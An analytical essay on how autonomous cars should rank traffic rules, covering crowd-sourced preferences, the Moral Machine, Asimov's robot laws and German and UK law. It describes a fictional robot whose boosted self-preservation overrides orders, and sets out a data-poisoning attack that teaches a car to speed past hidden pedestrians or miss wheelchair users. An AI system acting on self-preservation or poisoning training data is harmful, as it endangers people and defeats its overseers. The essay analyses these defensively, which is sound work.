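NHTSA also asked Tesla, for each crash, how the software had classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was correct, and what the car planned to do. The answers could show whether the car missed a red light or detected it and went anyway. Only the second would suggest a wrong priority. A Houston driver had complained that the software was "not recognizing traffic signals", which points to a perception fault that reordering the rules would not fix.

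In May 2026 the investigation was still open and included dozens of cases in which cars failed to stop at red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was on when a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old in New Jersey. This is evidence of a serious failure at a stop sign, but not that the car had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs. The regulator's published documents don't establish that either.

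Developers can test for the habit in simulation by giving the planner a correctly detected stop sign at an empty intersection and seeing whether the car stops. If it rolls through, a perception error can't be the cause. They can then add a pedestrian at various distances to find out how far away the pedestrian must be before the car treats the intersection as empty.

The next step is to show drivers a complete stop and a rolling one and ask which is more reasonable. They may still endorse some habits after making this comparison. Idaho has let cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign since 1982, so at least one legislature has considered and approved a form of rolling stop. Tesla's programmed feature came closer to that kind of scrutiny than a learned habit would, because critics could accept or reject its seven specific conditions.

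### Pedestrians who walk towards the car

Asking people for judgments avoids copying their careless habits, but others can have reason to dispute those judgments. *ScenicRules* describes a scenario where several pedestrians come close to the car. The default ordering favoured moving away from them, for example by changing lanes, because it ranked clearance above predictable driving. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the search for a better ordering put predictable driving first in this scenario.

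Chang and colleagues attribute the votes to who was responsible for the breach, since the pedestrians, not the car, had reduced the gap. They suggest that rules could distinguish breaches the car starts from breaches others start.

The annotators gave no reasons, so other explanations are possible. Many may have disliked the abrupt manoeuvre. The tested rules left out comfort, so the search could account for a preference for smoother driving only by reordering the rule groups it had. The annotators may also have found the gap large enough, as they apparently did in the Reasonable Crowd pair with pedestrians on the sidewalk. Or they may have thought that pedestrians can more easily avoid a car that drives steadily.

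Researchers could tell these explanations apart by making two videos with the same speed and the same smallest gap. In one, a pedestrian walks towards the car, and in the other, the car drifts towards a pedestrian who is standing still. People would choose between each video and an alternative in which the car moves away, equally gently in both cases. If people accept the small gap only when the pedestrian creates it, who started the breach matters to them. A third video, in which the pedestrian approaches on a crossing with right of way, would show whether people care about fault or only about who moved.

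### Whether blame should reduce protection

There are reasons to take fault into account. Road users rely on each other to behave predictably, and a car that swerved whenever somebody approached could endanger a cyclist in the next lane who had done nothing wrong. Anyone could also force the car aside by stepping towards it. Censi and colleagues took fault into account in their collision experiment.

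But that experiment involved two vehicles. A pedestrian who makes a mistake is as easy to injure as one who doesn't. Children, drunk people and people who can't see the car are more likely to walk into its path, so a rule that protects careless pedestrians less would harm these groups most. The car would also have to judge fault in about a second, while a court has months. Under many negligence laws, a pedestrian's carelessness reduces the compensation but doesn't end the driver's duty to take care.

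Blame therefore seems a sound basis for deciding who pays after a crash, but a poor one for deciding how hard the car should try to avoid it. A pedestrian's choices can, however, affect how much room the car should leave for comfort. An adult who walks within a metre of a crawling car has probably accepted that gap, so the car may not need to change lanes to widen it. This doesn't apply to a child chasing a ball, who hasn't chosen the gap.

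Engineers could reflect this by requiring a smaller gap when an adult approaches a slow car, while keeping a minimum based on speed and braking distance. Scoring a breach as zero whenever the pedestrian starts it would be a much bigger change, because it would remove one of the car's early reasons to slow down. *ScenicRules* kept collision avoidance in the top group throughout, so its swap never ranked avoiding a collision with a pedestrian below driving predictably. A developer who applied the swap more widely would still need to check what the car does in the seconds before a collision becomes likely.

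### What the Moral Machine found

The largest survey on car ethics suggests that people do hold it against pedestrians when they are at fault. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from visitors to a website in 233 countries and territories. In each decision, a car could not stop and would kill one of two groups, which varied in features such as size, age, sex, fitness and social status.

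The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also tended to spare pedestrians who crossed legally over those who crossed illegally. That preference was weaker in countries that were poorer or had a weaker rule of law, which makes it hard to infer a universal priority from it. Countries fell into three broad clusters based on their responses, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that included many Asian countries.

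Critics object to both the sample and the questions. The website's visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men. A real car can't predict with certainty who will die or reliably detect social status. The format also forced people to favour one side. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, and most did so for traits such as sex and social status. Without that option, a survey can make a weak preference look like a demand for discrimination.

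Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers need to know where the public would object to a rule, since even a well-reasoned rule may fail if people refuse to accept it. They did not propose that cars should simply obey the results. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) went further. It used the website's data to model the preferences of 1.3 million people, then decided new dilemmas by counting their predicted choices as votes.

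The objection about forced choices also applies to most studies of driving comparisons, because they too make people pick one option. But the survey is of little use for choosing between lane keeping and clearance, because it varied who would die, whereas most traffic priorities concern small risks and minor infractions. Some official guidance also forbids ranking people by traits such as age, no matter how many respondents favour it.

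### From what people prefer to what a car ought to do

Even a survey with a perfect sample, realistic questions and no errors would show only that people prefer one drive to another. To conclude that the car ought to choose the preferred drive, we need a further premise that the survey can't supply, such as that cars ought to do what most people prefer. Researchers could ask people whether they agree with that premise, but the answers would also be preferences, and we would need the same premise to conclude from them what cars ought to do.

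This old philosophical point is usually credited to David Hume, and it applies to expert verdicts and recorded driving as much as to votes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we need assumptions to work out what people want, and Hume's point is that we then need another assumption to act on it.

One reply to this argument is that people's judgments are still evidence about which priorities are right, much as the accounts of many witnesses are evidence about what happened. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out how this can work in the eighteenth century. If there is a right answer, and each person independently finds it with probability 0.6, the majority in a group of 25 is right about 85% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

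By the same calculation, if a shared bias lowers each person's chance of being right to 0.4, a majority vote of 25 people is right only about 15% of the time, and a larger crowd does worse. Helou and colleagues chose experienced drivers as annotators but did not require them to have any experience of walking or cycling in traffic. If drivers as a group underestimate how bad a close pass feels to a cyclist, adding more drivers will not correct the error.

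Another reply is that everyone on the street has a legitimate claim to influence the rules, even if an ethicist could write better ones alone, because driverless cars put them all at risk, including people who never agreed to ride in one. Leaving the rules to experts does not satisfy that claim, since even a wise panel has no mandate from the people who bear the risk.

But an annotation task doesn't provide that mandate either. Nobody elected the 65 annotators, and choosing a video is not voting for a traffic rule that will bind other people. A majority also can't waive a minority's protection. If most people are drivers and prefer that cars pass cyclists closely, the cyclists still have a legitimate complaint.

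Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a middle course in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies*. They treat data on public attitudes as one input, test it against ethical theories and principles, and revise whichever side is weaker. People can still disagree about which attitudes deserve weight, but the method requires engineers to give a reason whether they follow a clear public judgment or override it. A vote deserves more weight when the voters understood the choice, had no shared reason to get it wrong, and included the people at risk.

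### Who answered, and whether groups differ

Engineers should compare the people who answered with the people the priority affects, including those outside the car. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about three members in a representative sample of 65. Statistical weighting can give those three more influence on the result, but they may still not be typical of their group, and weighting can't represent a group with no members in the sample.

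Pooled results can also hide a conflict between groups. Suppose 100 people judge whether the car should hold its course as pedestrians approach.

| Main way of getting around | Hold course | Move away |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (80 people) | 56 | 24 |
| Walking (20 people) | 4 | 16 |
| Everyone | 60 | 40 |

The pooled vote favours holding course by 60 to 40, although four out of five walkers reject it. Pairs in the Reasonable Crowd data have 24 votes on average, so a sample with these proportions would include only about five walkers. Researchers would therefore need to combine many pairs that involve the same conflict before they could trust a difference between walkers and other voters. If the difference remains, collecting more votes won't remove it, and someone has to decide whose objection matters more.

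### Whether verdicts survive reflection

People who choose quickly between two videos may not endorse their choice after thinking about it. Researchers can check this by stating the learned priority in words, for example that the car will give pedestrians less room when they walk towards it, and asking the same people whether they accept it. They can also show the situation from the pedestrian's position, or ask people to choose without knowing whether they would be in the car or on the street.

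Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested this last idea in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. Participants were more likely to favour a driverless car that sacrificed its passenger to save more lives if they had first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Because their preferences changed so easily, such preferences are a weak basis for a fixed priority between rules.

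The researcher can also steer participants' reflection, so the study should vary the order of the arguments between participants and present both sides fairly. Repeating some of the original pairs without new arguments shows how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

### Which comparisons support each priority

Engineers should be able to produce the comparisons behind every priority in a learned ordering. If two rules are adjacent in a total order, engineers can swap them, keep the rest of the order fixed and recount the agreement with the votes. The comparisons whose predicted winner changes are the ones relevant to that priority.

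Suppose the original order gets 30 of those pairs right and the swapped order gets 10, but 28 of the 30 come from one scenario. The evidence is then mostly about one stretch of road, and a single misleading video could account for much of it. Engineers should look at the videos, read any reasons people gave, and collect examples of the same conflict in other places. For rules further apart in the order, they can list the pairs that the higher rule decides but the lower rule would decide the other way.

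Sometimes the swap changes nothing, which means the data never supported that priority. It may have come from the starting order, or from software that needed a complete ranking. Someone may also have deliberately fixed it regardless of the data, as with the safety-critical group in *ScenicRules*. The researchers chose to put that group at the top, so they need something other than the votes to justify its position.

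## Deciding which priorities to fix and which to learn

*ScenicRules* fixed one priority in advance, keeping the safety-critical rules on top, and let the votes affect only the rules below them. The best-known scheme for fixing every priority in advance is the three laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots in *Runaround* (1942). A robot must not hurt a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the first law. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two.

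The exceptions rank preventing harm above obedience, and obedience above self-preservation. Preventing harm therefore outranks self-preservation too, so all three pairs are ranked and the laws form a strict total order. In the stories, the manufacturer builds this order into every robot's brain.

| | Asimov's laws | A learned rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rank every pair of rules? | Yes | Often not, because the data leave gaps |
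| Can the order change? | Not once the robot exists | Yes, by hand or with new data |
| Does it grade breaches? | Not in the wording | Yes, with violation scores |
| Who sets the order? | The manufacturer | Engineers and the people whose choices they collect |
| What if every option breaks the top rule? | The laws give no answer | The car takes the option that breaks it least |

The last three differences cause most of the trouble in the stories. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats Asimov's fiction as a series of thought experiments about engineering. In the earliest robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Either choice breaks the First Law, because grabbing her hurts her and leaving her there lets her come to harm. To judge that being winded is less bad than being run over, the robot needs a violation score, which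 the law doesn't supply.

When two options look equally bad, some of Asimov's robots freeze. More advanced ones pick an option at random and stick to it. A rulebook needs no special provision for ties, since two trajectories with equal scores are equally good and the planner can take either.

The First Law can also conflict with itself. Hurting one person to save several breaks its ban on causing harm, and refusing to do so breaks its ban on allowing harm. Clarke finds different answers in different stories. In one, a robot may not harm anybody, however wicked. In another, it may do a minimum of harm to save a greater number. In a later novel, harm through action generally counts for more than harm through inaction. So even a total order over the laws can leave the hardest choices unresolved, because they arise within the top law. Similarly, in the collision experiment by Censi and colleagues,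 splitting the top rule by fault changed which vehicle the car hit.

Under strict priority, a top rule that counts every risk, however small, would decide nearly everything and the lower rules almost nothing, because two options almost never carry exactly the same risk. Suppose one route has a 1.00 in a million chance of injuring someone and another has a 1.01 in a million chance but is an hour shorter. The car would take the longer route, or would stay parked if it could. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* points out that robots that applied the First Law this thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or block their owners' plans because most plans carry some risk. A fixed top rule therefore needs a level of risk that it ignores, and someone has to choose that level.

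### A robot that runs in circles

*Runaround* takes place on Mercury, where two engineers need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. They send Speedy, a new and very expensive robot, to fetch some from a pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy is still circling the pool, and when the engineers get near the robot, it talks nonsense.

The engineers work out the cause. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model to protect a costly machine. The engineer who sent Speedy had given the order casually, which weakened the pull of the Second Law. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, so the danger to Speedy grows as it approaches. At a certain distance the pulls of the two laws balance, and Speedy stays there.

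Under the laws as worded, this could not happen. Obedience outranks self-preservation, so Speedy should have gone to the pool whatever the danger to itself. But the robot's brain uses something much closer to a weighted score, as some invented numbers show. Let the danger at a distance of r hundred metres from the pool be

10 / (1 + r),

which is 10 at the pool and less further away. The robot moves forward as long as the pull of the order exceeds the danger times the weight on self-preservation.

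| Pull of the order | Weight on self-preservation | Danger | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | As above | Reaches the pool, since 12 exceeds 10 |
| 5 | 2 | As above | Circles at 300 m, where 20/(1 + r) = 5 |
| 5 | 2 | Doubled | Circles at 700 m, where 40/(1 + r) = 5 |
| 25 | 2 | As above | Reaches the pool, since 25 exceeds 20 |

The first row shows how an ordinary robot behaves when given a normal order, and the second shows how Speedy behaves. In the third row, the engineers try to drive Speedy away by releasing more of the gas. It retreats, then drifts back as the gas disperses. The fourth row shows that a forceful enough order would have worked from the start.

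One of the engineers finally walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him. Speedy is so confused that he backs away at first, and he rescues the engineer only after a last desperate call. By then the older robot that the engineer rode out on is already coming to help, although he has ordered it to stay away. The First Law has so much more weight than the other two that no order or danger in the story can offset it. So it works like a strict priority, while the Second and Third Laws are close enough in weight to trade off against each other.

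The manufacturer in the story changed a priority for commercial reasons without changing the wording of the laws. A car company could do the same by publishing a strict ordering but running a planner whose weights are too close together to enforce it. A regulator who read only the published ordering would miss this. Testing the car with breaches of different sizes would reveal it, because the car's choices would change with the size of the breach, just as Speedy stays further away when the danger is stronger.

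Strict priority would not have fixed everything, though, because an ordering can act only on what the machine knows. The engineers' lives depended on the selenium, but Speedy was told only that they needed some. If it had known their lives were at risk, the First Law would have sent it to the pool regardless of the balance between the lower laws.

### Adding a law at the top

In 1985, Asimov added a Zeroth Law that took priority over his other three laws of robotics. Under it, a robot must not harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. The First Law applies only where it doesn't conflict with the Zeroth Law.

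Clarke explains that a strict reading of the original laws would have a robot protect one person even if that endangered humanity's survival. The addition reverses this. In the table, 1 means the action breaks the law.

| Action | Zeroth Law | First Law | Rank before 1985 | Rank after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the person | 1 | 0 | First | Second |
| Sacrifice the person | 0 | 1 | Second | First |

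The First Law changed only in its position. Censi and colleagues allow new rules only at the bottom of a rulebook to prevent reversals like this.

The Zeroth Law is also much harder to measure than the laws below it. One character in the novel objects that you can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. Another says that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities. Under strict priority, the vaguest measurement therefore overrides all the more precise ones. If an engineer ranked "keep traffic in the whole city as safe as possible" above not hitting the pedestrian ahead, the car could hit that pedestrian because of a rough estimate of the effects on thousands of other people.

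Deleting part of a top rule can be just as dangerous. In one of the stories Clarke discusses, robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so officials order robots without the clause that forbids allowing harm through inaction. Such a robot could let a heavy weight fall towards somebody, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free not to catch it. Each step seems permissible by itself. A car with a similar rule could accelerate towards a pedestrian while it still had room to brake, and no rule would then require it to brake. A rulebook avoids this particular problem because its rules score the whole trajectory, including the collision at the end.

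### What critics object to

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics, whatever the machine's moral status. Anderson, who later designed GenEth with Michael Anderson, bases her argument on another Asimov story, "The Bicentennial Man", in which a robot named Andrew asks a court for its freedom.

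Philosophers have proposed conditions for having rights, such as being able to suffer, being self-aware, or being able to want the right in question. Andrew seems to meet most of them, so forcing it to obey people amounts to slavery. Anderson concedes that any of this would be hard to establish for a real machine.

Anderson then supposes that the robot has no rights. In the story, a group of bullies order Andrew to take itself apart. The Second Law obliges it to obey, and the First Law stops it from resisting in any way that might hurt them. Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, and Anderson expects the same of people who are free to abuse robots. She says this argument is stronger the more the machine resembles a human.

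Neither argument has much force against a car's rulebook, because a car doesn't resemble a person and the rules in dispute concern pedestrians, lanes and speed limits rather than obedience. The claim in Anderson and Anderson (2011), *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, that Asimov himself rejected the laws in that story has little force here either. Even if that reading is right, the story's objection is to servitude, and someone could share that objection while still favoring a strict order of priority.

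Her other objection does apply to cars. In a published discussion, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson calls the hierarchy itself the most significant problem. She follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that duties are prima facie, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a given situation. If every duty can sometimes be overridden, none belongs permanently at the top. Michael Anderson gives the example of a robot's duty to maintain itself, which should come first when nothing else is pressing and give way when its user is in serious danger.

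For rules in the middle of a rulebook, she is probably right. People accept a slight drift over the centre line to gain clearance, but presumably not an unlimited one. For human safety, her objection seems right only about small risks. A car has to accept some tiny chance of hurting somebody or it could never move. But it is hard to think of a lower traffic rule, such as lane keeping or comfort, that should ever outweigh a serious risk to a person's life. Most of her counterexamples would not apply to a top rule that ignored risks below a set level and took absolute priority above it.

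Anderson acknowledges that Ross's approach also lacks a procedure for deciding which duty takes priority. She suggests learning one from ethicists' judgments about cases, as GenEth later did. So she rejects fixed hierarchies but doesn't endorse copying people. She points out in the discussion that humans are not ideal and that we can do better than model their behaviour. Michael Anderson doubts that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from systems trained on data that nobody has vetted.

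The First Law also has practical problems. It requires a robot to recognise people infallibly and foresee every harm that its inaction might allow, which no robot does. It also makes the robot responsible for safety, but in law a robot is a product, and the people who make and deploy it are responsible. If a rule instead forbids a company to deploy a car below a certain safety standard, a court can hold the company to it.

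Google DeepMind's AutoRT system used language models to choose tasks for a fleet of robots in 2024. Its designers gave it a written "robot constitution" based partly on Asimov's laws, but they also made the robots stop automatically if the force on their joints became too great, and had a person with an off switch keep them in view.

Asimov's stories are weaker evidence against fixed priorities than they seem. He needed the laws to go wrong to have a plot, and in a passage that Clarke quotes, he is relieved that their ambiguity always gave him a new angle. Such stories are useful for finding ways an ordering can fail, but not for estimating how often one would.

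### Why fix any priority at all

A fixed priority makes a car easier to predict. A cyclist who signals and moves out to pass a parked van needs to know that the car behind will give way, and can't be expected to know which company's data the car learned from. Machines are well suited to keeping a fixed priority. Anderson argues that they can follow a consistent set of principles rigorously, whereas people abandon theirs when they get carried away by emotion.

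It is also easier to hold someone to account for a priority that a person wrote down, as with Tesla's programmed rolling stop. Clarke worries that most of a machine's values will be implicit and their effects scattered across the system, making them hard for a later generation with different values to change. Values spread through a large neural network are far harder to change than any in the stories. That difficulty is a reason to keep priorities in an explicit list, where an engineer can find and replace a single entry.

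Fixed priorities also protect against bad data. Two models rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle. An ordering that already ranked pedestrians first could not have made that mistake, however few pairs in the data compared the two collisions.

The main drawback of a fixed ordering is that a mistake in it goes into every car at once and stays there until somebody acts on evidence from the road. So "fixed" should mean that the learning software can't change a priority, but people still can. A regulator who finds that a priority leads to bad outcomes needs a way to revise it, and should record the date and reason so that others can check the revision.

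### Fixing the top and learning below it

Censi and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their example of an autonomous taxi, the top rules protect human safety, and people write them as formulas. The bottom rules cover comfort and progress, and engineers learn some of them from observed behaviour. Lower rules are more likely to be specific to one vehicle or company.

The paper divides responsibility for the priorities in much the same way. The examples in the table fit that division but do not come from the paper.

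| Priorities | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human safety over everything else | Nobody needs to reopen it | Not hitting a person comes before staying in lane |
| Others that affect safety or liability | Regulators, after an informed public debate | Whether a collision that is the car's fault is worse than one that isn't |
| The rest | Manufacturers, by hand or from data | How much comfort to give up for a quicker journey |

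The middle row is there because engineers should not make such choices on the public's behalf. Regulators would publish a short, shared specification, and each company could fill in the rest in its own way. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a promotional page from the company that owned nuTonomy, describes a similar arrangement, in which driving styles would vary between manufacturers as they do between people, but all cars would follow an agreed set of prioritised principles. Under it, public officials could also use the rulebook as a guide when drafting regulations.

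That agreed set would have to be more precise than Aptiv's page. Aptiv promises that "safety and comfort" come before everything else, while the illustration in Censi and colleagues ranks comfort last. A car programmed to follow the promise literally might brake too gently for a red light to keep its passengers comfortable.

The line between the second and third rows is harder to draw than the line between the first and second. Censi and colleagues suggest that the minimum distance from an obstacle is a great candidate for learning, since it would let a car adapt to local driving culture. That seems harmless enough when the obstacle is a parked car, but with a cyclist it is a safety matter. If drivers in some city habitually pass cyclists with half a metre to spare, a car that learns from them will too, even though the order of the rules is unchanged.

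One way to decide which priorities to fix is to ask who bears the consequences. The trade-off between comfort and speed mostly affects passengers, who can choose another taxi, but a cyclist can't choose which cars drive past. For rules that protect people outside the car, regulators could set a minimum level of protection and allow learning only to increase it. German law already requires drivers who overtake a cyclist to leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. Data could show that people prefer more room on a fast road, but couldn't justify leaving less than the legal minimum.

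### Whether bad data could make the car unsafe

Censi and colleagues claim that a car with safety rules at the top of its hierarchy can keep learning without ever compromising safety, "not even with adversarial data", meaning data designed to mislead it. They give no proof, but part of the claim is easy to prove.

Suppose one safety rule strictly outranks all the others, and trajectory y has a lower (better) score on it than trajectory x. Any rule on which y does worse than x ranks below the safety rule, so y passes the rulebook test against x. But x fails the test against y, because x does worse on the safety rule and no rule outranks it. So y is strictly better. A planner that picks a best trajectory will therefore always pick one with the lowest available safety score, regardless of what the lower rules are or who supplied the data for them.

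The proof is about safety scores, and a low score protects people only if it reflects the danger they are in. An attacker who can't change the top rule could still exploit a mismatch between the score and the danger, as the following case shows.

A car drives down a street with a limit of 50 km/h, past a row of parked vans that could hide somebody. Its top rule scores collisions with people it has detected. A lower rule makes it slow down where it can't see, by an amount learned from data. An attacker supplies thousands of recordings in which drivers don't slow down, so the car learns to pass the vans at 50 km/h rather than 30. Because the car detects nobody, both speeds score zero on the top rule, and its speed depends on the corrupted lower rule.

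Then a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. Assume the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed past the vans | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | Stops about 6 m short |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h |

As soon as the pedestrian appears, the car follows the top rule and brakes as hard as it can. But by then, following the lower rule has already left it with no safe option.

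The remedy is for the top rule to score risk before anyone appears, as Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks can. The car would then count the chance that somebody is behind the vans and slow down regardless of what the recordings show. But this brings back the problem with the First Law. The risk is lower still at 20 km/h and lowest at zero, so the designers have to set a level of risk below which the top rule no longer applies. An attacker who could raise that level through the data could again make the car less cautious, so the level has to be fixed by hand along with the rule.

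Corrupted training data can also undermine a fixed top rule by changing what the car measures. In Censi and colleagues, the formula for the top rule is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, and no data will alter that formula. But the car usually relies on learned software to identify human bodies. If someone corrupts the training images so that the software misses people in wheelchairs, a trajectory that hits one of them gets a violation score of zero. Asimov's characters notice the same weakness in the First Law, which protects only whatever the robot's designers have defined as human. Clarke points out that the designers could base that definition on skin colour, height or accent.

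The claim therefore holds if the top rule measures danger correctly, including danger that isn't yet visible, and if learning can't change the rule, its thresholds or its inputs. These conditions are hard to meet, and the data used to train a car's perception need at least as much protection as the data on people's preferences. Even when the conditions are met, bad data can cause other kinds of harm. For example, a car might learn to block junctions or drive everywhere at walking pace without ever hitting anyone.

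### Priorities that traffic law already sets

The law already ranks some pairs of rules, so nobody needs to debate their order or collect votes on it. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, puts the instructions of an officer directing traffic above traffic lights, signs and road markings, so a car should go through a red light if an officer waves it forward. The treaty also puts traffic lights above signs that regulate priority, and signs above the general rules of the road.

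German law follows the same order but adds that an officer's signal doesn't release drivers from their duty of care, so the car should still stop if a child runs in front of it. Learning any of this from preferences would make little sense, because conflicts between an officer's signal and a red light are rare in recorded driving, and a majority who preferred to ignore the officer would be wrong about the law.

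Germany has also ranked some crash outcomes. An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry concluded in 2017 that when a car can't avoid all harm, it must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission rejected any distinction between people by features such as age or sex. It also considered choices between one human life and another too dependent on the situation to standardise.

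Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, in force since 2021, made much of this binding for driverless vehicles. Their accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. A rulebook would represent this as a tie rather than an unranked pair, because no later refinement may turn it into a ranking. A developer in Germany therefore may not add a preference for sparing the young, no matter how many respondents share it.

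The same section covers cars that cannot continue without breaking traffic law. Such a car must enter a safe state, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre that would let it continue, and a human "technical supervisor", who need not be in the vehicle, decides whether to approve it. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line would wait, propose crossing the line, and go only if the supervisor agreed. Obeying the line therefore takes priority over making progress unless a person approves an exception.

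Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a looser test. A self-driving vehicle must travel safely and legally, and it counts as travelling legally if the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This allows an occasional breach but doesn't specify which rule should give way. The Act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver would cross a line into an empty lane to avoid a crash, so the standard supports the priorities people already accept in easy cases, but it gives a manufacturer much less help with disputed ones.

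The German procedure could also produce evidence that no crowd study has. Each time a supervisor approves or refuses a manoeuvre, an identifiable person with legal duties decides a real conflict, and the car has to supply data about the situation. Engineers could treat these decisions as expert judgements and infer priorities from them. If supervisors approved crossing the line around a stationary vehicle in hundreds of cases with a clear view ahead, and refused whenever the view was blocked, engineers could propose a well-supported exception. The legislature could then decide whether cars may apply it without a supervisor's approval.
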